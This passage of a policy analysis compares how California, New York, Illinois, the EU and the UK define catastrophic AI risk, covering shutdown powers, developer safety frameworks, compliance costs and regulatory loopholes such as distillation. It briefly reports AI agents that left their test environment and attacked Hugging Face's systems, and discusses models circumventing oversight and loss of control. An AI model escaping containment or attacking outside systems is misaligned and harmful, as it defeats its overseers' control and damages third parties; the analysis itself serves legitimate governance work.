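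A 48-hour deadline would be shorter than New York's and much shorter than the five days the EU's Code allows for a cyber breach. A company rarely understands an attack within two days. OpenAI was still finding affected platforms a week after its first announcement. The first report would have to be a brief warning, so later updates would matter more. SB 53 makes those updates optional.

The report also proposes minimum safety standards set by the state and continuous scrutiny by licensed evaluators. It would also let officials limit how much computing power a company devotes to AI systems that develop their own successors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents these measures as a replacement for letting companies set their own baseline standards.

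None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Wiblin, who supports the plan, notes that a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure could take effect at once but would need a two-thirds majority in both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and take effect about three months after the session ended.

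### When a definition can shut a model down

Under the California proposal, developers would have to prepare and test ways of shutting down their models, and would be responsible for acting first. The state could step in if a developer failed to act. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A state order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

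A shutdown power needs a more precise trigger than a reporting duty because its mistakes do much more harm. Suppose a loosely worded trigger covers ten events a year, only one of which is a real emergency. With a reporting duty, officials would read nine unnecessary reports and might still learn something from them, whereas a shutdown power would needlessly cut off a service to hospitals, businesses and other customers nine times.

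A vague definition also makes a shutdown order harder to defend in court. Wiblin expects developers to argue that the shutdown power violates due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. A company has a stronger case if it could not have known which events would lead to an order. If a judge suspended the order for that reason, a dangerous model might start running again. Officials who expected to lose in court might also hesitate to issue an order in an emergency.

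SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would be a poor trigger if legislators copied it unchanged. A "foreseeable and material risk" has no time limit, so the proposal sensibly adds that the threat must be imminent. But the definition's casualty and damage thresholds would still be of little use in an emergency, because officials with an hour to decide can't count casualties that haven't happened or tell whether an attack will cost $900 million or $1.1 billion.

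If Californian officials had learned of the Hugging Face attack while it was happening, they could not have shown that it would cause more than $1 billion in damage. They might have relied on the alternative criterion, a serious risk of losing human control, because the agents had already left their test environment. But under that criterion, they might also have acted against an agent that left its test environment and only read public websites.

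Officials would also have had to decide what to shut down. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that carried out the attack, had just been released to the public. Stopping the test might have been enough, while withdrawing Sol would have cut off customers whose copies had nothing to do with the attack. Officials would have been required to use the least restrictive measure, which was probably stopping the test. A good definition would make this clearer by distinguishing a model from the copies of it that are out of control.

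Legislators could base the trigger on facts that officials can check quickly, such as whether a model is running on computers its developer doesn't control, or is still attacking outside systems after the developer has tried to stop it. Such a test could be precise without making officials wait for deaths. It would still have to allow for dangers nobody has foreseen, which is the best argument for also keeping some general wording and relying on quick court review. Even a perfect definition would not make every shutdown possible, because, according to Al Bayan, the state's own report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable.

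## How can a developer comply with all the definitions at once?

A large developer that offers its model in both the EU and the United States needs a safety framework that satisfies several regulators before any incident occurs. It can base one framework on the widest definition of risk and use it everywhere, or it can write a common core on topics such as testing and security and add a separate part for each jurisdiction.

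A worldwide framework has to combine the definitions, because none is the widest in every respect. The EU's definition covers election manipulation and cyberattacks that people direct, both of which the state laws leave out. But the state laws cover more models that developers keep in-house, and they don't exempt dangerous information merely because another chatbot also provides it.

Choosing a common core instead would save such a developer little testing, because it has to assess the EU's risks anyway. The main difference is which promises each regulator can enforce. California can fine a large frontier developer for breaking its own framework, but no court has settled whether that covers promises about risks outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. If a company promised in a worldwide framework to withhold any model that could manipulate an election, and then released one, California's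 attorney general could argue that it broke SB 53, even though election manipulation falls outside that definition. The company could reply that the promise isn't part of its framework, because SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks.

A common core avoids this problem if the company makes its EU promises only in the EU part. But someone has to keep all the parts consistent. If engineers change a cyber threshold in the core, lawyers have to check every jurisdiction's part, and California may require a published justification. If they miss one, the company could be left with two contradictory promises that it can't both keep.

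Both approaches have precedents. METR (2025) published an example of a single framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. CSIS found four measures, including a safety framework, that appear repeatedly in American and international rules, so a common core of measures could meet many of the requirements.

### OpenAI's merged definition

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes close to being a single document for all the definitions. It serves as OpenAI's safety framework in California and as the public summary of its framework in the EU. It uses "systemic risk" to mean both the EU's systemic risk and California's catastrophic risk. It doesn't mention New York or Illinois, but their definition is almost the same as California's.

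OpenAI's framework takes its numbers from California's SB 53 and most of its list of risks from the EU's Code. Its definition of severe harm gives the example of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property, and to which the model materially contributed. The framework covers the Code's four specified risks and puts the crimes listed in SB 53, such as murder and extortion, under loss of control.

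The casualty figure in OpenAI's framework leaves out serious injuries, which count under SB 53. An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 60 would pass SB 53's threshold but not OpenAI's. The omission probably doesn't break the law, because the framework gives the figure only as an example and adopts the statutory meanings elsewhere. But an employee who relied on the figure could wrongly dismiss such an attack.

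OpenAI divides cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk into three tiers each. The tiers describe what a model can do, not how many people it might harm. For example, a model reaches Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI has to judge separately whether that ability could lead to harm above the legal threshold.

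The framework also covers less internal use than SB 53. It applies to models used inside the company "in some cases", for risks from a model circumventing oversight. SB 53 gives circumvention as only one example of a risk from internal use. An employee's use of an unreleased model to plan an attack might be covered by SB 53 but not by the framework.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic keeps its legal duties and its voluntary policy in separate documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what Anthropic thinks developers should do, whether or not the law requires it. OpenAI also has a voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently from the document OpenAI uses to comply with the law.

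Anthropic's announcement of the compliance framework describes a tiered system for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage and loss of control. "Cyber offence" is the Code's term, but the list as a whole is closer to California's risk pathways. The list doesn't include harmful manipulation. Anthropic must assess that risk as a signatory of the Code, but it could do so in a document it sends only to the AI Office.

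A company can drop a voluntary commitment more easily if it keeps its voluntary policy separate from its SB 53 framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its voluntary policy in February 2026, arguing that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not weaken any of its existing safeguards. Because the commitment was in the voluntary policy, California's attorney general probably couldn't have enforced it as part of an SB 53 framework. Dropping it is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which include a similar promise.

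A voluntary policy can still create legal risk. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, so a company could violate it by claiming in a voluntary policy to have safeguards that it doesn't have.

### Google DeepMind's own terms

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't discuss any of the four laws. It uses some of the AI Act's vocabulary, such as "high-impact capabilities", but its main terms for harm are "severe" and "significant", and it gives no numbers for either.

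Google's "Critical Capability Levels" mark the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its lower "Tracked Capability Levels" concern significant harm. A biological attack with 40 casualties might belong at the lower level, so Google could address that risk even though the attack falls below the states' casualty threshold. But Google has no lower level for cyberattacks. Its only cyber level applies to models that give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". It is unclear whether the $300 million attack on the payments company would qualify.

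Google measures this additional harm against a world without generative AI. That is similar to the states' rule that another chatbot's answers don't count as public information. But when deciding whether to release a model, Google may consider rival models. It reasons that if they are just as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

That is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of one release. But if every developer reasoned this way, the danger could spread through the industry without any company having to judge its own release unacceptable. The danger could still be a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53, but the law lets the company decide whether to accept it. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

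### A cyber capability in five jurisdictions

OpenAI's Tier 2 for cyber offence shows how one finding leads to different duties. A model reaches this tier if it gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

Imagine that a company with $10 billion in revenue uses OpenAI's tiers and has signed the EU's Code. In March 2028 it finds that its new model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, has reached Tier 2. Staff already use the model, and the company plans to release it in all five jurisdictions, whose laws have not changed. It estimates that, without safeguards, the model would help:

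- 100 criminal groups to steal $20 million each per year
- one group to attack widely used software and cause $3 billion in damage, with a 1% chance per year

People would direct the attacks in both cases. The EU's definition of cyber offence covers both, so the company must decide whether the risk is acceptable and add safeguards if it isn't. The thefts total $2 billion but probably don't count under the state laws, because each is a separate incident. The software attack is large enough but probably doesn't count either, because people would be supervising the model.

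A model that automates an attack for a criminal group may also be able to carry one out alone, so the company has to consider that possibility too before it can conclude that the model poses no catastrophic risk. Tier 2 doesn't separate the two abilities, whereas Tier 3 refers explicitly to attacks "without human intervention". A developer that wanted its tiers to match state law could divide Tier 2 by how much supervision the model needs.

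| | Assessment | Publication | Filing | Audit or outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | All large-scale cyber offence, whoever directs it | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Framework and Model Report to the AI Office | Normally outside evaluators, but no compliance audit |
| California | Attacks without meaningful human oversight | Framework and transparency report | Regular summaries of any assessment of internal use | None required |
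| New York | As in California | As in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | None required |
| Illinois | As in California | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit report | As in California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and the redacted audit report | Independent audit every year |
| UK | The company's own severe-risk thresholds, under the Seoul commitments | Framework, under the Seoul commitments | None required | Testing by the AI Security Institute, if the company agrees |

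In the US, the company must publish a transparency report because it is releasing a frontier model, and file a disclosure statement because it is a large frontier developer. Reaching Tier 2 doesn't trigger any American filing by itself, but it affects what some of these documents contain. If the company concludes that the model poses no catastrophic risk, its transparency report could summarise the cyber assessment briefly, without explaining how much the model helps human hackers.

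The tier matters more in the EU, because the company must justify in its Model Report why the remaining risk is acceptable. According to METR (2026), the report must also describe the model's architecture and capabilities, the company's safeguards and any part outside evaluators played. If further training moved a released model from Tier 1 to Tier 2, the earlier justification might no longer hold and the company would have to update its report.

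The Illinois auditor would check that the company had run and reported the cyber tests it promised, but would not decide whether a Tier 2 model is safe to release.

### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms, and the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models have systemic risk.

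Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It is therefore in the same position as a full signatory on systemic risk, but must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. It later agreed to sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, as Reinisch announced in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026), but that code doesn't deal with systemic risk. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code either.

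The AI Act's duties still apply to a company that doesn't sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a "gap analysis" comparing them with the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code.

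A company that refuses to sign the Code has more freedom to define risk. It could argue, for example, that its model's ability to persuade people isn't a systemic risk, whereas a signatory must assess harmful manipulation. But if the company chose the gap analysis, it would have to explain why it had left manipulation out, so the Code's definition would still affect it. Signing is probably simpler for a company that already tests for all four specified risks.

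### Where a single document falls short

Harmful manipulation is the hardest risk to cover in a shared document. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and publishes no tiers for this risk, although the Code requires signatories to set them. Google has a manipulation level, which it also calls exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release often addresses influence campaigns better than testing it beforehand. That is plausible, because the harm depends on how many people a campaign reaches. But OpenAI still needs to decide how much risk would make it withhold a model.

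OpenAI could set out its policy on the EU's additional risks in the full framework it gives the AI Office. Including it in the public version might create a promise that California could enforce. A company that uses one document for both the EU and California therefore has a reason to be vague about those risks, even when its internal policy is detailed.

The regulators also need different versions of the same information. The states require developers to publish their frameworks, with redactions where necessary, while the Code requires a public summary only where it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office receives technical details that could help attackers or competitors. California's summaries of risk from internal use are also confidential, but they go to a different body and may cover models the company has not released anywhere.

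OpenAI's framework treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document. The two reports can share test results, but the company can't simply publish what it sends to the EU's AI Office. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says developers can use their existing system cards, the reports they publish with new models, as California's transparency reports. A company could therefore write one detailed internal report, publish part of it as a system card and send a fuller version to the AI Office.

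### Liability for false statements

Using one text for several regulators also makes it easier to mislead one of them by accident. Suppose a company used OpenAI's merged term and wrote that its safeguards "reduce systemic risk to an acceptable level". The AI Office would take this to include human hackers and election manipulation. If the company had tested only for attacks by a model acting alone, the statement might be accurate about catastrophic risk but false about systemic risk. The company could avoid this by specifying which legal term it means in each such claim.

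A company that writes separate documents may contradict itself. Suppose its Model Report to the AI Office states that the model raised inexperienced hackers' success rate in a test from 10% to 40%. The company could still truthfully state in its Californian report that it found no catastrophic risk. But if it wrote that its cyber tests had raised "no significant concerns", California could use the Model Report as evidence that the statement was misleading. The company would find it hard to rely on SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith if it already had the 40% result when it made the statement.

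The attorney general would first have to learn about the Model Report, perhaps through a whistleblower or a lawsuit. An Illinois auditor who saw both documents might also notice the contradiction.

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the EU fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessment and safety practices after this year's incidents. If a company told the Commission that it had materially changed its framework but published no change in California, one of the two regulators would have reason to ask for an explanation.

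These comparisons matter because regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them. Uuk also reports on an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results.

Companies that share a framework also need to decide who is legally responsible for it. At OpenAI, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance in the EU. An error in the shared framework could create problems for both.

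### What compliance costs

No one appears to have published a measurement of what it costs a developer to comply with all these laws, or with any one of them. The European Commission says signing the Code reduces a company's administrative burden, but gives no figure. Critics who call the laws expensive have not measured the cost either.

The extra cost for the largest developers may be fairly small compared with what they already spend on testing. Anthropic says much of its compliance framework reflects practices it had followed for years. The new expenses include lawyers, filings, the yearly Illinois audit and a share of the regulators' costs in New York and Illinois.

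The Code probably adds more work than the state laws do. METR reports that the Code calls for outside evaluators for most new frontier models, and at least every six months afterwards for a company's most capable ones. The Code also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. A company that started this testing only when the model was otherwise ready would add at least four weeks to its schedule, though it could test an earlier version during training.

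Compliance takes up a larger share of a smaller developer's staff. If the EU's duties took four full-time staff, that would be 13% of the workforce at the open-weight company with 30 employees, but less than 0.1% at a company with 5,000. The smaller company would have no duties under the state laws, so a common core would help it little. It would do better to write its framework for the EU alone, and add a section for California only if it planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations.

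## Do the differences let developers avoid regulation?

A developer would gain little by moving its headquarters, because most of these rules depend on where it offers or runs its model. Better options include releasing a smaller model or not launching in the EU. Companies have done several of these things, though usually for reasons that have little to do with the definitions.

### Where each law applies

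Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the rules for general-purpose models to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A Californian company that moved to Singapore would keep its Article 55 duties as long as it still offered its model in the EU.

New York's act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a developer that leaves New York avoids the act only if its models are no longer developed, deployed or operating there. Illinois uses a similar test for registration but sets no territorial limit on the other duties.

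California's SB 53 has no territorial clause, so read literally, it covers anyone in the world who has trained a frontier model. A US constitutional doctrine called the Dormant Commerce Clause would probably narrow that scope, because it stops states from excessively burdening trade with other states. MultiState suggests that New York's territorial limit could help its act survive a challenge under that doctrine.

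The doctrine probably would not help a company that moved to Texas but kept its customers in California. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A developer that offered nothing in California would have a much better case.

In Britain, the Seoul commitments are promises that companies made themselves, so they apply wherever a company is based. The Online Safety Act also covers foreign services with a significant number of British users.

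A company's location matters more for enforcement. The EU would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff, assets or paying customers there. The AI Office could order the company to withdraw an open-weight model, but people who had already downloaded it would still have it.

### Five ways to reduce the duties

| Method | What permits it | Observed or only possible |
|---|---|---|
| Staying under a threshold | State laws cover only models above 10^26 operations, and reserve most duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue | A possibility that critics raise |
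| Delaying or withholding an EU release | Article 2 depends on placing a model on the EU market | Observed, but companies gave other reasons |
| Keeping a model internal | Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before release | Observed, with other likely reasons |
| Reading "serious incident" narrowly | Article 3(49) lists only certain harms | An unreported incident, with no known motive |
| Testing less thoroughly | SB 53 asks for a summary of "any assessment" of internal use | Limited testing observed, with no known motive |

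### Staying under a threshold

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff". Companies might stop training just below 10^26 operations, or arrange their business to stay under the $500 million revenue threshold.

Splitting a company in two wouldn't get it under the revenue threshold, because the text that AGORA reproduces counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. But an investor without control is not an affiliate, so a laboratory with $50 million in revenue could have a very rich minority shareholder and still not count as large. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that grew from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not have the extra duties until January 2028. These gaps help young companies, but an established one is unlikely to give up revenue to avoid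 publishing a safety framework.

Limiting compute to avoid regulation usually wouldn't be worth it either. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and a leading developer could lose far more in sales by releasing a weaker model. If a company did limit compute, outsiders might not notice. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI tracked about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and three above 10^26. Steady growth in training runs could produce that pattern without any avoidance, and many of the compute estimates are too rough to show a cluster just below 10^26.

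Distillation is a more practical method. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it internal, and uses its outputs to train a smaller model with 5 × 10^25. If the company sells only the smaller model, it probably doesn't have to publish a transparency report or tell the states about incidents involving that model. The company is still a frontier developer because of the larger model, and its framework must cover that model's internal use. The smaller model would still be well above the EU's threshold.

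The version of New York's act that passed in 2025 covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators dropped the provision from the final text. CSIS thinks they probably realised that a rule about one technique would miss small, powerful models made in other ways. Developers already distil models to make them cheaper to run, so a regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had done so to avoid the law.

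Companies can also lobby for different thresholds. The first version of SB 1047 covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. After start-ups and open-source developers objected to the bill, its sponsor removed that test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding EU rules on foundation models. Such rules might have affected the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha.

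Later changes are harder to attribute to companies. A draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to propose ways to manage the risk if smaller developers' models might be catastrophically dangerous, but legislators dropped that provision. CSIS links New York's removal of mandatory outside evaluation to fierce opposition, but it doesn't attribute either change in coverage to lobbying.

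### Leaving the EU out

A developer can avoid the AI Act's duties for a model by not placing it on the EU market and explicitly excluding EU use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), if another company builds the model into a product that it sells in the EU, the original developer is normally the provider, even if it released the model only outside the EU. If the developer has explicitly excluded EU use, the company selling the product becomes the provider instead.

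That company would then have to evaluate and protect a model it did not train and perhaps cannot inspect. Few businesses would want to do this, so an exclusion would probably keep the model out of European products altogether. The developer would lose sales in a market of about 450 million people and still have the same duties in the American states.

Some companies have accepted that loss, at least for a while. According to the research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that Smith cites, companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU. Meta told the news site Axios in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Press reports linked the decision to data protection law.

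The systemic-risk rules probably do not explain why Meta withheld models from the EU. By the Commission's formula, the largest of the Llama 3.2 models that Meta withheld that autumn used roughly 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. In the same month as its statement, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in the EU, although that text model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold.

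Other companies also gave reasons unrelated to systemic risk. Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023 after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information. Apple delayed AI features in the EU in 2024, citing the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. All these cases predate August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. They show that companies are willing to leave the EU out of a launch, but not that Article 55 would cause them to.

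A delay may also have a cause outside Europe. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not US citizens. Someone who counted the releases missing from Europe that summer without checking the reasons could wrongly blame the AI Act.

### Keeping a model internal

A developer that sells a chatbot but keeps the underlying model private can't rely on the EU AI Act's exclusion for research and testing in Article 2(8). Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the Act treats a model as on the market once its developer sells a system built on it.

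Recital 97 of the EU AI Act is unclear about models that stay inside a company. It exempts some purely internal uses but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The AI Office could cite that sentence to claim authority over an unreleased model. But a recital cannot create a duty, so the developer of a pure research model probably has the better argument that the obligations don't apply.

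This gap could matter a great deal because the AI Office is least likely to see the models that a company considers too dangerous to release. The US states' rules on internal use narrow the gap.

Companies do keep powerful models internal, but the following two cases are not good evidence that they do so to avoid regulation. OpenAI said it did not intend to release one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026. Developers need to test models before release, and Anthropic had a good safety reason to restrict access because Mythos could find software flaws on its own.

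### Reporting and testing less

A company that reads Article 3(49) narrowly can conclude that a cyberattack by its model is not a serious incident, although the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice suggest that it is. If the company doesn't report the incident, someone else may reveal it, as security researchers did with the RubyGems incident. OpenAI had filed no formal report on that incident, but it did notify the Commission about the Hugging Face incident, so its conduct doesn't show that it consistently reads the definition narrowly.

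Weak testing is harder to detect than a missing report. A developer that does not assess its internal use of its models may have nothing to summarise for California, but one that does test can still choose how thoroughly to do so. If a model succeeds at a dangerous hacking task in 2% of attempts, a test with 20 attempts has about a 33% chance of producing at least one success, while a test with 200 attempts has a 98% chance. A company that made only 20 attempts could often report, truthfully, that it had seen no dangerous behaviour.

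In the US states, a company is limited mainly by its own framework. If it promised 200 test attempts and made only 20, California's attorney general could sue and an Illinois auditor might notice, but a vaguer promise would carry much less legal risk. The EU is the strictest, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art.

CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Only three of the seven companies in it reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. The index shows that limited testing was common before any of these laws could have encouraged it. It predates SB 53's duties, so the companies weren't limiting their tests to reduce what they had to report to California.

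### Does the strictest market set the rules?

Some scholars expect large, strict markets to raise standards elsewhere. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the EU does it. If making one product for the whole world costs less than making several versions, a company will follow the strictest rules among the markets it isn't willing to leave. The political scientist David Vogel had earlier described a "California effect", named after the state's car exhaust standards.

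Whether the differences let developers avoid regulation depends on which activities they can divide between markets. A developer trains a model once and protects one set of weights, so strict EU rules on testing and security are likely to benefit users in Texas too. But reports and release dates are easy to divide. A developer can tell the AI Office about an incident without telling anyone in California, and can launch a model in New York months before launching it in Paris.

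Brookings similarly argues that SB 53 "effectively establishes a national compliance standard", because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices in other states. Brookings also suggests that California would accept compliance with standards like those in the EU AI Act, but SB 53 allows only federal rules as a substitute, and only for incident reporting.

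Legislators have copied California too. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York substantially overhauled its original act, and Illinois then used much the same text. New York gave up its ban on releasing dangerous models to match a milder Californian law, which doesn't fit the idea that the strictest market sets the rules for the others. Illinois did add a stricter rule, the yearly audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that companies have time to work out how to combine their Illinois compliance programmes with those for the other two states.

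CSIS argues that American and European rules are similar because they evolved together between 2023 and 2025, through the same people and companies. It doubts that a Brussels effect explains the similarity. For example, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the Code and the expert report that Newsom commissioned. Many of the same civil society groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, as did Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The compute thresholds go back to an American executive order, which a Brussels effect does not easily explain.

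Shared authorship explains why the laws are similar better than it explains how companies behave. A rule could originate in the US and still change what companies do worldwide once the EU makes it binding. A better test of this Brussels effect is a requirement that only the EU imposes, such as assessing harmful manipulation, which none of the three state laws includes. OpenAI's framework covers manipulation but publishes no tiers for it, and Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework does not list it. This suggests that the Brussels effect is weak where the EU differs most from the states. Testing for biological weapons and cyberattacks is much more uniform across companies, but the leading ones were already doing some of it voluntarily.

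Some American legislators have tried to use the EU's rules directly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to either publish a safety protocol and a transparency report or agree to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. A company that already met the EU's requirements could gain legal protection in Illinois with little extra work. But the frontier AI act that Illinois passed in July accepts only federal substitutes for its own requirements.

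### A precedent from banking

Banking shows what can happen when a small difference in definition saves a lot of money. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses. Under the international rules of the early 2000s, a bank normally needed about $80 million of capital for $1 billion of ordinary business loans.

A bank could reduce the capital it needed by moving loans into a separate legal entity called a conduit, which borrowed from investors for short periods. The bank promised to provide cash if those investors stopped lending, so it kept most of the risk. But many regulators required little or no capital for promises lasting less than a year. From 2004, American banks needed about $8 million in capital for $1 billion of loans held this way, while many European banks needed none.

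Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without Risk Transfer*, found that banks had put assets worth $1.3 trillion in conduits, off their own books, mainly to reduce the capital they had to hold. Spanish and Portuguese regulators required the same capital whether loans were in a conduit or on the bank's own books, and banks there generally did not set up conduits. When investors stopped lending to conduits in 2007, the banks that had used them bore most of the losses. Spain's strict rules had protected Spanish banks but had not changed what German or American banks did.

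Distillation is the closest parallel in AI to banks moving loans into conduits, because it can remove a developer's legal duties while leaving much of the danger. But the comparison fails in two ways. A bank saved more capital with every loan it moved, whereas a safety framework costs about the same whatever the model's size or danger. The loans also stayed the same after the move, while a developer that uses less compute or leaves out the EU usually ends up with a weaker model or fewer customers.

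Developers would have a stronger incentive to avoid regulation if the duties were more burdensome. A developer might not redesign a model to avoid publishing a report, but it might if training with more than 10^26 operations meant waiting months for official approval.

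## Could the jurisdictions agree on one definition?

A common definition would close some of the gaps between the laws. Governments could base it on the OECD's terms for AI incidents, the states' formula, the EU's list of risks, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, or the limits on probability that nuclear and aviation regulators use. The table compares these models on the main parts of a definition.

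| Candidate | Models covered | Risk pathways | Harm threshold | Model's contribution | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD terms | Any AI system | Any | In words | Direct or indirect | "Could plausibly lead to" harm |
| State formula | Above 10^26 operations | Three | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Material | "Foreseeable and material" |
| EU list | The most advanced general-purpose models | Four, plus any others the provider finds | In words | Significant | Estimated by the provider |
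| Capability thresholds | Any model that developers can test | One for each capability | Usually unstated | Measured in tests | Usually unstated |
| Probability limits | Any | Any | A number | Estimated | A number |

### Words, numbers and lists

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, published its definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). An "AI incident" is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. An incident is "serious" if, for example, someone dies. A "serious AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

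These terms would suit incident reporting. The OECD's list of harms is close to the one in Article 3(49) of the AI Act, and the term "hazard" covers near misses, which the EU and Californian rules mostly leave out. But the terms apply to every kind of AI, so a fatal accident with a warehouse robot would count as a serious incident. Whether an event is a "disaster" also depends on which community it harms. An attack that injured 60 people might overwhelm a small island's hospital but not London's hospitals, and a developer testing its model can't know which place an attacker would choose.

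American legislators keep copying the states' formula, which is an advantage. But if the EU adopted it, providers would no longer have to assess election manipulation or most hacking directed by people. The EU's list would be equally hard to adopt in the US, because a duty to test how well a model persuades people would invite free-speech objections under the First Amendment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft federal bill, even has a section on "preventing censorship".

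Capability thresholds avoid both problems, because governments could agree that a model is dangerous if it can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, without agreeing on how many people the pathogen might kill. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, did not produce any.

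Measurement is the main obstacle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for relying on capabilities that nobody has an agreed way to evaluate, including loss of control and help with biological weapons. It also cites the precedent of a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, the US still had no settled definition of what companies must report.

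### Limits on probability

Rules for large airliners in the US and Europe require failures that would probably destroy the plane to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 per year. For nuclear sites, the British regulator's basic limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents that kill 100 or more. The industrial limit uses almost the same number of people as the states' formula, but it also sets a maximum probability, which the formula does not.

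Suppose regulators applied the limit of 1 in 5,000 to the risk that each AI model adds. A developer estimates that, without safeguards:

- five groups a year would use its model to try to make a toxin
- the model would raise each group's chance of success from 1% to 2%
- one successful attack in ten would kill at least 50 people

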